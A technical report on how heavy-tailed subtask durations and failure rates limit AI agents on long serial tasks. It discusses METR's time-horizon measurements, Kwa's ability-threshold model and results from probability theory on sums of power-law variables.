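# Heavy-tailed subtask durations and whether limited agents can complete long serial tasks

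## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many actions to complete a job instead of answering one question. Agents do short jobs more reliably than long ones. Two older branches of mathematics, the statistics of waiting times and survival analysis (the study of how long things last before they fail), can help answer two questions: how fast agents' success falls as jobs get longer, and whether an agent of fixed ability could eventually finish a job of any length.

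The usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and reports the length at which each agent succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked what such a figure could mean. If an agent can do an 8-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task, which looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row?

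A limited agent might fail to complete a long serial task for two reasons. It may make a mistake on one step without noticing, which makes any work that builds on the mistake worthless. Or it may get stuck without making a mistake, because a step drags on, and a longer task has more steps where this can happen. This report covers both.

They are hard to tell apart in the data. METR limits the time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each run can use, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A run that reaches the limit with the task unsolved counts as a failure like any other, though METR does check whether the budget was large enough. Transcripts help a little. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, sorted samples of failed runs by cause.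 Of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed and 8 from giving up too early. Of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model, 2 came from repeating a failed action and 16 from giving up too early. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, agents do both of these things when they are stuck on a step, and together they account for more than half of the failures in each sample.

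### Time: averages and tails

A serial task consists of n subtasks, or steps, that the agent must finish in order, so the total time is the sum of the step times. For example, if nine steps take 1 minute each and a tenth takes 91 minutes, the task takes 100 minutes, and making the nine quick steps instantaneous would save only 9 of them. The median step (the middle one when steps are ordered by duration) takes 1 minute, while the mean is 10 minutes. Because the total always equals n times the mean, the typical step can be a very poor guide to how long serial work takes.

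How bad this can get depends on how common very long steps are. Under an exponential distribution, the standard model for a wait that has no memory, very long waits hardly ever occur: if the mean is 10 minutes, about one step in 22,000 lasts longer than 100. A heavy tail is a distribution in which very large values are far more common than that. The simplest kind follows a power law,

P(time above x) = x^(−a),

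where x is in minutes, no step takes less than one minute, and a is the tail exponent. With a = 1, one step in 100 lasts longer than 100 minutes and one in 1,000 lasts longer than 1,000.

For this distribution the median is 2^(1/a) minutes, and the mean is a/(a − 1) minutes when a is above 1. At a = 2 the median is 1.4 minutes and the mean is 2. At a = 1.1 the median is only 1.9 minutes, but the mean is 11. At a = 1 the median is 2 minutes and the mean is infinite, because each doubling of duration adds the same amount to the mean. Steps that last between 1 and 2 minutes contribute about 0.7 minutes. Those between 2 and 4 minutes are half as common and twice as long, so they also contribute about 0.7, as do those between 4 and 8, and so on without limit.

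Every step under this distribution ends, even though the mean duration is infinite, but the average duration never settles down as more steps are completed. When a = 1/2, about one step in ten lasts longer than 100 minutes, and about one in a hundred lasts longer than 10,000. A task with ten times as many steps therefore typically has a longest wait about a hundred times as long, although the later steps are no harder in kind than the earlier ones. An agent facing such durations slows down without limit as its tasks grow. In one simple model, the number of approaches the agent knows determines whether it faces this slowdown. A dead end, meaning a subtask that the agent will never finish however long it works, is worse, but a heavy tail by itself does not imply one.

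### Failure: survival, hazard and independence

The other trouble can be described with a survival curve, which gives the share of runs that have not yet failed at each point in the task. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs are still sound after the first hour's worth of work and 60 after the second. The curve falls by the same amount each hour, but the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next small stretch given no failure so far, rises. It is 20% in the first hour and 25% in the second, because 20 of the remaining 80 runs fail. If the hazard stayed at 20% an hour, the number of sound runs would fall from 100 to 80, then 64, then 51. Ord proposed that agents have a roughly constant hazard, which would give each agent a half-life, as a radioactive isotope has.

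He uses this to explain the puzzle. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. So by the 50% standard, the agent can do a one-day task but not a two-day task, even though Tuesday's work is no harder than Monday's.

The multiplication is valid only if the two days are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the other. Suppose the agent always succeeds at half of all projects and always fails on the Monday of the rest. It still gets through 50% of Mondays, but whenever it succeeds on Monday, it is certain to succeed on Tuesday. Its success rate on two-day projects is therefore 50%, the same as on one-day projects.

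Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. METR reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on the mixed third, and a second stretch of work is always as hard for it as the first, its chance of getting through two stretches in a row is about 42%, well above the 25% expected if the stretches were independent. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length are called heterogeneity, or frailty, and they make it risky to infer how an agent behaves within a task from its average over many tasks.

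### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, 50% unless stated otherwise. Kwa and colleagues based the first estimates on 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single actions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from the HCAST collection, take from a minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. The other seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are research-engineering problems that take eight hours each.

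To put a length on the tasks METR paid professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt them. It took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, and for 21 tasks without such attempts it used researchers' estimates. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and every run scored as a success or a failure. The last step fits a curve for each agent:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

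Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, an agent with a 2-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of success on 24-minute tasks and about a 36% chance on 4-hour tasks.

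Two numbers, h and β, describe the whole curve. The 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately, so a change in results on the longest tasks can shift it. The method cannot measure horizons at very high reliability. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Human time is a mixture

A 16-hour horizon describes the size of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works on its own, as people often assume. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time, which is where a heavy tail would show.

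A task's time label also depends on which human is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same repair could be labeled a one-hour task or a task of more than a day. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so METR's horizons are best read as the time a newcomer to the code would need.

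Its way of averaging human completion times reduces the influence of the slowest attempts, which make up a heavy tail. It uses the geometric mean, so if one person solves a task in 1 hour and another in 9, the average is 3 hours, compared with an arithmetic mean of 5. It also excludes failed attempts, and on the two collections of longer tasks only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the failed attempts taken into account, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time (how long it takes for the best horizon to double) changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend looks much more robust than any single horizon.

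The deeper problem is that human time combines the number of steps in a task with the length of each step, which the mathematics needs to keep separate. A ten-hour task might consist of 600 one-minute steps, or of an hour of easy steps and one step that takes nine hours. An agent that makes occasional mistakes would struggle most with the first task, and an agent that gets stuck would struggle most with the second, yet both tasks have the same position on METR's axis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that difficulty for an AI rises unevenly with human time. The paper estimates this relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, instead of assuming a straight line in the logarithm of time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending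 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR does not count a collection of independent tasks as one long task. By its definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This weakens Ord's puzzle somewhat, because the second half of a 16-hour task in the suite depends on the first and may well be harder as a result.

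### Where measurement stands in late 2026

Models' time horizons have grown so fast that the suite is running out of tasks long enough to measure them. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind those estimates took people 8 hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error.

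The larger suite soon stopped giving precise estimates for the best models. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval is wide because bounding a model's horizon requires tasks it can't do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, guessed that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In May METR gave an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

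METR reported its next round of results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' ability to do AI research, and its full title adds that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes new tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report by MIT Technology Review. One of the tasks that call for judgment was to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

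Figures from everyday work are much lower than those from METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. On METR's suite, he reads the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours. Some of the gap may come from how tasks are timed, since a specialist can finish in minutes what takes METR's newcomers much longer, but Naam argues that the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

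OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives success rates by task length for the company's own research tasks. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If doing a task twice as long were the same as doing the shorter one twice, with independent chances of success each time, the rate would have fallen from 46% to about 21%.

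## A model in which ability decides whether long tasks stall

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, has proposed a toy model in which an agent slows down without limit on long tasks if it knows too few ways of doing each step. For each of a task's n subtasks, the agent knows Q approaches, meaning ways of doing the subtask, and Q is the model's measure of ability. The time X that a single approach takes follows the power law introduced earlier, with a minimum of one minute and tail exponent α:

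P(X > x) = x^(−α)

On each subtask, the agent uses the fastest approach it knows. Suppose it knows two ways to find a bug. If reading the code would take 40 minutes this time and testing earlier versions of the program would take 3, the subtask takes 3 minutes. Both approaches may be slow on the next subtask. The times are independent across approaches and across subtasks.

Kwa's main claim is that Q has a critical value. Above it, an agent finishes any task in an expected time proportional to n, and below it, the typical time per subtask keeps rising as tasks get longer. He published this informally and without proofs, so the derivations below are not his.

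### Where the threshold comes from

A subtask takes longer than x minutes only if every one of the Q approaches does. The approaches are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and Q copies of x^(−α) give

P(T > x) = x^(−αQ),

where T is the time for the subtask. This is another power law, with tail exponent a = αQ. Each extra approach adds α to the exponent. If α = 0.25, one approach takes more than 10,000 minutes one time in ten. The faster of two approaches takes that long one time in 100, and the fastest of four takes that long one time in 10,000.

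The mean of a power law with tail exponent a is a/(a − 1) when a is above 1 and infinite otherwise, so the mean time per subtask is finite only when αQ is above 1. The ability threshold is therefore Q = 1/α.

With α = 0.25 the threshold is 4 approaches. Just above the threshold, an agent that knows five approaches needs 5 minutes per subtask on average, and learning a sixth cuts that to 3. The average falls to 2 minutes with eight approaches, 1.33 with sixteen and 1.14 with 32. No subtask can take less than a minute, so an agent at twice the threshold already works at half the maximum speed, and further ability helps little.

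### How total time grows

Above the threshold, the expected total is n × a/(a − 1), because the subtask means add up. Below it, the expected total is infinite even when n is 1, so the mean is the same for short and long tasks. A typical total, such as the median, is more useful there.

The slowest subtask gives a first estimate. Out of n subtasks, about n × x^(−a) take longer than x minutes. This number falls to one at x = n^(1/a), so the slowest subtask typically takes about n^(1/a) minutes.

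The others must be added. Subtasks shorter than a cutoff c contribute, per subtask, the integral of x × a·x^(−a−1) from 1 to c. When a is below 1 this equals

a/(1 − a) × (c^(1−a) − 1).

With n subtasks and the cutoff at c = n^(1/a), the contribution is roughly a/(1 − a) × n^(1/a). The slowest subtask's duration also grows like n^(1/a), so the total does too. When a = 1, the cutoff is n and the integral is log n, so the total grows like n log n.

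Seismologists also need to add up quantities that follow a power law, because the energy released by earthquakes follows one. Zaliapin, Kagan and Schoenberg (2005), in *Approximating the Distribution of Pareto Sums*, simulated ten million totals for each of several exponents and numbers of terms, using a power law with a minimum of 1. Their figures apply directly to Kwa's model. With α = 0.25 and times in minutes, they are as follows.

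| Approaches the agent knows (Q) | Tail exponent (a) | Median total, 10 subtasks | Median total, 100 subtasks | Range of the middle 96% of totals, 100 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 351 | 34,628 | 2,960 to 25 million |
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 636 | 338 to 5,852 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 23 | 269 | 203 to 583 |

An agent with six approaches takes about twelve times as long to complete 100 subtasks as it does to complete 10. With two approaches, it takes about a hundred times as long, 24 days instead of six hours. The median time with two approaches is close to 3.45n² minutes when the number of subtasks, n, is large, so 1,000 subtasks would typically take between six and seven years, compared with about two days for the agent with six approaches.

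In the last column, the luckiest 2% of agents with two approaches finish 100 subtasks in about two days or less, while the unluckiest 2% need more than 47 years. Two runs at the same task could therefore suggest very different abilities.

Faster hardware is a poor substitute for more approaches. If everything runs 1,000 times faster, the agent with two approaches can do a task only about 32 times as long in the same time, because its total time grows with the square of the task's length. An agent above the threshold could do a task about 1,000 times as long.

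Insurance mathematicians, who study losses with infinite mean, have proved a stronger result than a rising median. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) shows that the average of several independent power-law variables with infinite mean is at least as likely as a single one to exceed any given limit. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) extends this to averages over different numbers of variables, showing that an average over more variables is at least as likely to exceed any limit as an average over fewer. For an agent at or below the threshold, a longer task therefore makes a high average time per subtask more likely, whatever counts as high. At a = 0.5 the median of this average is 4 minutes for one subtask, 7.5 for two, 35 for ten and 346 for a hundred.

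When means are finite, the intuition behind insurance holds again: averaging makes the result less spread out, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains. For an agent above the threshold, the average time per subtask therefore becomes more predictable as its tasks include more subtasks.

### The slowest subtask

Below the threshold, when a is between 0 and 1, the slowest subtask's share of the total does not shrink towards zero as n grows. The share varies from one task to the next, but the average ratio of the total to the slowest subtask approaches 1/(1 − a). Nguyen (2018) brings together these classical results in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*.

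At a = 0.5 this ratio is 2, and according to Nguyen's limiting formula the slowest subtask takes about 63% of the total time on average. Adding thousands of subtasks doesn't reduce this share, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to meet an even slower subtask. Zaliapin and colleagues approximated the sum by its largest term, and at a = 0.5 this gave the 98th percentile of the total to within 3%.

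When the mean is finite, the slowest subtask's share of the total shrinks to zero as n grows. At a = 2, their exact formula shows that the total averages about 17 times the slowest subtask when n is 100, and about 176 times when n is 10,000. The threshold separates these cases too, though at a = 1 itself the share falls slowly. The total of 100 subtasks is still only about five times the slowest.

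Probabilists call the general phenomenon the principle of a single big jump. When a sum of heavy-tailed terms is very large, the most likely explanation is that one term is very large. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) calls this principle "a cornerstone of heavy-tailed thinking". It is usually stated for unusually large totals, not typical ones.

In this form the principle also applies to agents above the threshold. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) gives a precise version for power laws with any exponent below 2. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) points out that the principle holds for a wider class of distributions, including some with thinner tails than any power law, such as the Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes, with shape parameter k below 1.

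*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) illustrates the contrast with the sum of two Weibull terms. Suppose two subtasks together took a very long time. If k is below 1, one of them almost certainly took nearly all of that time. If k is above 1, the tail is lighter than exponential, and each subtask probably took about half.

In Kwa's model, an agent with six approaches (a = 1.5) thus spreads its time over many subtasks on an ordinary task, but when it finishes extremely late, one subtask usually causes most of the delay. A single huge delay in a slow run is therefore not evidence that the agent is below the threshold. Better evidence would be that the slowest subtask takes up the same share of the total time as tasks get longer.

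### What being stuck means

An agent below the threshold still completes, with probability one, every subtask and every task with a finite number of subtasks. Kwa describes such agents as getting stuck, which is stronger than the mathematics supports.

The slowdown is also only polynomial: total time grows like a fixed power of n. With α = 0.25, that power is 4 for an agent with one approach, 2 for an agent with two and 4/3 for an agent with three. When a task becomes ten times as long, these agents need about 10,000, 100 and 22 times as much time, respectively. On tasks of ordinary size, an agent just below the threshold would be hard to tell from one just above it.

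Far below the threshold, even polynomial growth can make long tasks impractically slow. With one approach, the slowest of 100 subtasks typically takes about 440 million minutes, or more than 800 years. A second approach cuts the median time for all 100 subtasks to 24 days.

In Kwa's model, more time always helps eventually, so modeling dead ends requires a different assumption. If each approach had a 50% chance of never working, an agent with eight approaches would have no working approach for one subtask in 256. About a third of its 100-subtask tasks would contain at least one such subtask, and more time would not help the agent complete them.

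### Choosing the fastest approach

In the model, the agent uses the fastest approach without spending any time finding out which one that is. A real agent rarely knows this in advance.

The agent doesn't need to know in advance which approach is fastest if it can put an approach aside and resume it later. It spends a minute on each of its Q approaches in turn, repeating this until one works. If the fastest approach needs m minutes, the agent will have spent about m minutes on each of the others by the time it finishes, so the subtask takes about Qm minutes. Multiplying all the agent's times by about Q leaves the tail exponent at αQ and the threshold at 1/α.

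The extra time does change how many approaches are worth using. The mean time per subtask is now about Q × αQ/(αQ − 1), which is lowest at Q = 2/α, twice the threshold. With α = 0.25, the mean is 25 minutes for an agent that takes turns among five approaches, 16 minutes for eight and 21 for sixteen. An agent that knows sixteen approaches but cannot tell which are better should therefore take turns among only eight of them. Running the approaches at the same time on separate copies of the agent would avoid the delay but use about as much computation.

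An agent that picks one approach at random and stays with it does far worse. Its time on the subtask has tail exponent α whatever Q is, so it does no better with sixteen approaches than with one.

Even a small rate of bad choices makes the mean infinite. Suppose an agent with sixteen approaches picks the fastest 99% of the time, and otherwise picks at random and never changes course. A random approach takes more than 10,000 minutes one time in ten, so about one subtask in 1,000 takes that long. A task of 100 subtasks should take a little over two hours, but about one in ten such tasks takes more than a week. The agent that takes turns between approaches does not know in advance which is fastest, but it stays above the threshold because it never commits to a slow one.

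For Kwa's threshold, then, whether the agent can recognize the best approach matters less than whether it will leave a bad one. An agent that repeats a failing action, as some of METR's did, could know many approaches and still behave as if it knew only one.

### Independence between approaches

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one approach being slow doesn't make the others more likely to be slow. Similar approaches break this condition. Suppose an agent knows eight approaches, each with α = 0.25, but they form two families of four, and approaches in the same family take the same time. The agent then has two independent chances per subtask instead of eight. Its tail exponent falls from 2 to 0.5, and its typical time for 100 subtasks rises from about 200 minutes to about 34,600.

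Approaches may also differ in how heavy their tails are. The exponents of independent approaches add, so the mean is finite when they sum to more than 1. One approach with an exponent of 0.9 gives a lighter tail than three with exponents of 0.25 each.

A harder problem for the model is that a subtask can itself be difficult. If a program has no documentation, for example, reading it, testing it and rewriting it may all take longer. A factor Z, drawn separately for each subtask, can represent this by multiplying the times of all the approaches. If Z is independent of the approaches' own times, the mean time for the subtask is a/(a − 1) times the mean of Z. If Z has an infinite mean, so does the subtask's time, however many approaches the agent knows.

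More generally, if Z follows a power law with exponent γ, the subtask's tail exponent is the smaller of γ and αQ. Once αQ exceeds γ, additional approaches still save time but no longer thin the tail. With γ = 0.8, no agent of this kind would cross the threshold.

The model's conclusion depends on this assumption more than on any other. A modest number of alternative approaches eliminates long delays that occur because the agent tried the wrong thing, but ability in Kwa's sense can't eliminate delays that occur because some subtasks are extremely hard whichever approach the agent tries. The agent could still improve by learning approaches that avoid the shared obstacle, but Q would not reflect that improvement.

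### Independence between subtasks

Dependence between subtasks can change how the typical total grows, but the threshold for a finite mean stays at Q = 1/α. This is because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means whether or not the terms are independent.

In the extreme case, every subtask in a task takes the same time, perhaps because the whole project is either easy or hard for the agent. The total is then n times a single draw, and its median is proportional to n even below the threshold. With a = 0.5 and 100 subtasks, the median is 400 minutes instead of 34,628. The agent is quick on some projects and very slow on others, but a longer project doesn't make a typical subtask slower. In Kwa's model, the median grows steeply because each subtask is another chance for a very long delay.

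The median total still grows steeply when the dependence between subtask times is weaker. Suppose the subtasks come in blocks of ten, with equal times within a block and independent times between blocks. The median total for 100 subtasks is then ten times the median total for 10 independent subtasks, or about 3,500 minutes. This is a tenth of the median for 100 independent subtasks, but it also grows with the square of n as more blocks are added.

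Sums of heavy-tailed terms can still reach extreme values when the terms are moderately dependent. *Asymptotic results for tail probabilities of sums of dependent heavy-tailed random variables* (2011) shows that, under conditions that restrict the dependence, the chance of a total exceeding a very high limit is at least about as large as the sum of the chances that each term exceeds the limit by itself.

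Correlation between subtask durations can change what stalls look like. *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021) solves a model in which a big jump carries over into later steps, so a very large total comes from the jump together with the steps that follow it. The equivalent for an agent would be a bad design decision that takes days to make and then slows down everything built on it. The record of such a run would contain a long slow stretch, with no single subtask responsible for most of the time.

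### Tails that are not power laws

Kwa suspected that many heavy-tailed distributions besides the power law would produce the threshold. This is true of distributions whose tails approach a power law. Taking the fastest of Q approaches still multiplies the tail's exponent by Q, so a threshold appears near the same place. *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) proves that the rise in average times also occurs with other infinite-mean distributions, including the Fréchet and the Burr.

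For some heavy-tailed distributions, long tasks do not stall at any level of ability. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Its tail is heavy but its mean is always finite, so even an agent with one approach finishes long tasks in time proportional to n. More approaches make the agent faster, but the time stays proportional to n for every value of Q.

On tasks of realistic length, though, a lognormal can look much like a power law below the threshold. If the median subtask takes one minute and the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 3, the mean is about 90 minutes. Half of that mean comes from the roughly one in 740 subtasks that take longer than 8,100 minutes. A task of ten subtasks usually contains none of these, so it finishes much faster than the average for its length. As tasks grow from tens of subtasks to thousands, the typical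 time per subtask climbs towards 90 minutes and then levels off. An observer with data only on shorter tasks could easily mistake the climb for a slowdown without limit.

A cap on the power law has a similar effect. Earthquake energy, for example, follows a power law whose exponent Zaliapin and colleagues put at about two thirds. That exponent would make the mean infinite, but the energy available in the Earth is finite, so the power law must break down for the largest earthquakes. If no subtask could take longer than a year, an agent with a = 0.5 would have a mean of about 24 hours per subtask. Its total time would grow roughly with n² up to several hundred subtasks and in proportion to n after that.

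Some tails are so heavy that the fastest of Q approaches has an infinite mean for every Q. One example is P(X > x) = 1/(1 + log x), which falls more slowly than any power law. An agent facing this tail would be below the threshold at any ability. Yet with sixteen approaches, only about one subtask in 65,000 would take longer than 2.7 minutes, so the problem would probably go unnoticed on a task of a few hundred subtasks.

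## Where heavy-tailed durations come from and where they have been measured

Kwa's threshold exists only if the time an approach takes has a power-law tail or something close to one, and his model assumes this without deriving it. When he published it, a commenter asked whether there was a formal argument for heavy tails, and Kwa replied with examples. Someone who needs a fast sorting algorithm might think of mergesort fairly easily, but heapsort might take ten times as long because it requires inventing a new data structure, and most other ideas would not work at all. Grandmasters who play many weaker opponents at once show that some people can play chess at a given level more than 1,000 times faster than others. A crossword clue might take him a second, or an hour or longer.

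The times in these examples vary widely, but that doesn't show they follow a power law. A lognormal distribution can span as many orders of magnitude, and its mean is always finite. The examples also mix several kinds of variation. The sorting algorithms are different approaches to one subtask, as in the model, but an idea that never works is a dead end rather than a slow approach. The chess example compares different minds, and the crossword example compares different subtasks for the same mind.

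Formal arguments for heavy-tailed durations exist, but each replaces the assumption of a power law with another assumption, in one case about how much information the agent lacks and in another about how likely each attempt is to succeed.

### Searching for missing information

Suppose a subtask requires L bits of information that the agent lacks, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If only one of the 2^L possible combinations of answers works and the agent guesses blindly, it needs about 2^L tries, or about 1,000 for 10 bits and about a million for 20.

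Now let L vary between subtasks according to an exponential distribution with rate r, so that P(L > l) = e^(−rl) and the average subtask lacks 1/r bits. The search time T = 2^L exceeds x when L exceeds log₂ x, so

P(T > x) = e^(−r · log₂ x) = x^(−r/ln 2).

This is a power law with tail exponent r/ln 2. Its mean is infinite when r is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), which means that subtasks lack at least 1.44 bits on average. Each extra missing bit doubles the search, so the mean is finite only if, for any number k, fewer than half of the subtasks that lack more than k bits lack at least k + 1.

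With an average of 3 missing bits, the tail exponent is 0.48. The median subtask takes about 4 tries, but one in ten takes more than 120 and one in a hundred takes more than 14,000.

The same mathematics appears in many fields. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) explains that exponential relationships arise naturally in many processes, so combining two of them can account for a power law that would otherwise look surprising. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a version by Reed and Hughes, in which populations grow exponentially and go extinct at a constant rate, so their sizes at extinction follow a power law. Population size corresponds to search time, and age at extinction to the number of missing bits.

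Reed and Hughes's result also covers random processes that grow exponentially only on average, according to *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015). For example, one missing bit could double the search and another could triple it, and the tail would still follow a power law. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the idea to a paper by Willis and Yule and describes its rediscovery for scientific journals in 1970 and for websites in 1999.

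The weak point of the argument is the unexplained assumption that L, the number of missing bits, follows an exponential distribution. If L is the sum of many small, independent gaps in the agent's knowledge, it will be roughly normal, and 2^L will be roughly lognormal. If L has a standard deviation of 4.3 bits, this is the lognormal discussed earlier.

The search must also be blind, meaning that the agent can't tell when part of a guess is right. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicked at the correct digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries. Similarly, an agent that can check each bit separately needs at most 2L tries instead of about 2^L, and its search time no longer has a heavy tail. A test that points to the faulty line gives a programmer this kind of feedback. A program that crashes gives much less, because the programmer may have to get several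 guesses right before anything changes. This mechanism should therefore matter most where partial progress is hard to see.

Learning can shorten the search without changing the tail exponent. If training supplies five of the missing bits on every subtask, hard subtasks take 1/32 of the time. But the exponential distribution is memoryless, so among subtasks that still lack information, the number of missing bits follows the same distribution as before. The exponent stays at 0.48 and the mean stays infinite. If training instead supplies half of the missing bits on every subtask, the exponent doubles to 0.96, as it would if an agent in Kwa's model knew twice as many approaches. Supplying two thirds of the bits raises it to 1.44, which makes the mean finite.

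### Search programs that get trapped

Similar arithmetic can apply to repeated runs on a single problem. A program that builds a solution one choice at a time may make a wrong choice early and then explore everything that follows from it before going back. Suppose that moving the mistake one level earlier doubles the wasted search, and that the chance of a mistake at least that early is multiplied by 0.6. If the number of levels has no limit, the running time has a tail exponent of log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74.

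In this case the delay comes from bad luck in one run, not from the problem itself, so a fresh attempt may finish quickly. Gomes, Selman, Crato and Kautz wrote about heavy-tailed behavior in satisfiability and constraint satisfaction problems, where a program must find values that meet many conditions. Two later papers, *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) and *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022), concern stochastic local search, in which a program starts from a guess and repeatedly changes part of it. "Long-tailed" is a broader term than "power law" and includes the lognormal, which has a finite mean, so a long tail in running times does not imply an infinite mean.

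### Subtasks of mixed difficulty

A heavy tail can also arise when no single subtask has one. Suppose each attempt at a subtask succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that the agent needs more than j attempts is (1 − p)^j, which falls exponentially as j grows. With p = 0.5, fewer than one subtask in 1,000 needs more than ten attempts.

The chance p that an attempt succeeds can vary between subtasks. After j attempts, the agent has probably finished the subtasks with p well above 1/j but not those with p well below it. The unfinished share is therefore roughly the share of subtasks with p below 1/j. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), this share is proportional to j^(−b), so the number of attempts needed to finish a subtask has tail exponent b.

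The calculation is exact when p is uniform between 0 and 1, which corresponds to b = 1:

P(more than j attempts) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^j dp = 1/(j + 1).

Half of the subtasks need only one attempt, but the tail exponent is 1, so the mean number of attempts is infinite.

The mean is infinite only if subtasks can have success rates arbitrarily close to zero. If p is uniform between 1% and 100%, the mean is only 4.7 attempts. Lowering the minimum p to one in a million raises the mean to about 14. With a smaller b, more subtasks have very low success rates, so the mean depends much more on the hardest ones.

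Whether this mechanism supports Kwa's threshold depends on how p varies across approaches to the same subtask. If each approach has its own independent p, the exponents add, so an agent that takes turns among Q approaches has tail exponent bQ. If all approaches to a subtask have the same p, the exponent stays at b however many approaches the agent knows, as with the shared difficulty factor Z. Data from an agent with one approach would look the same in both cases.

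### Repeated attempts by language models

Language models are well suited to testing this mechanism because researchers can run the same model on the same problem many times. Earlier work found that when models make k independent attempts at each problem in a collection, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of k. When the success rate is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems that remain unsolved.

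Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law is puzzling, because the chance of failing all k attempts at any single problem should fall exponentially with k. They confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems and showed that the power law comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate across problems follows a power law in k with exponent b if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

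Their mathematical data come from seven models in the Pythia family of small open language models, tested on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The fitted exponent rises from 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). By the fitted formulas, after 10,000 attempts per problem the smallest model would leave about 74% of the problems unsolved and the largest about 13%. Halving the largest model's unsolved share from there would take more than six times as many attempts.

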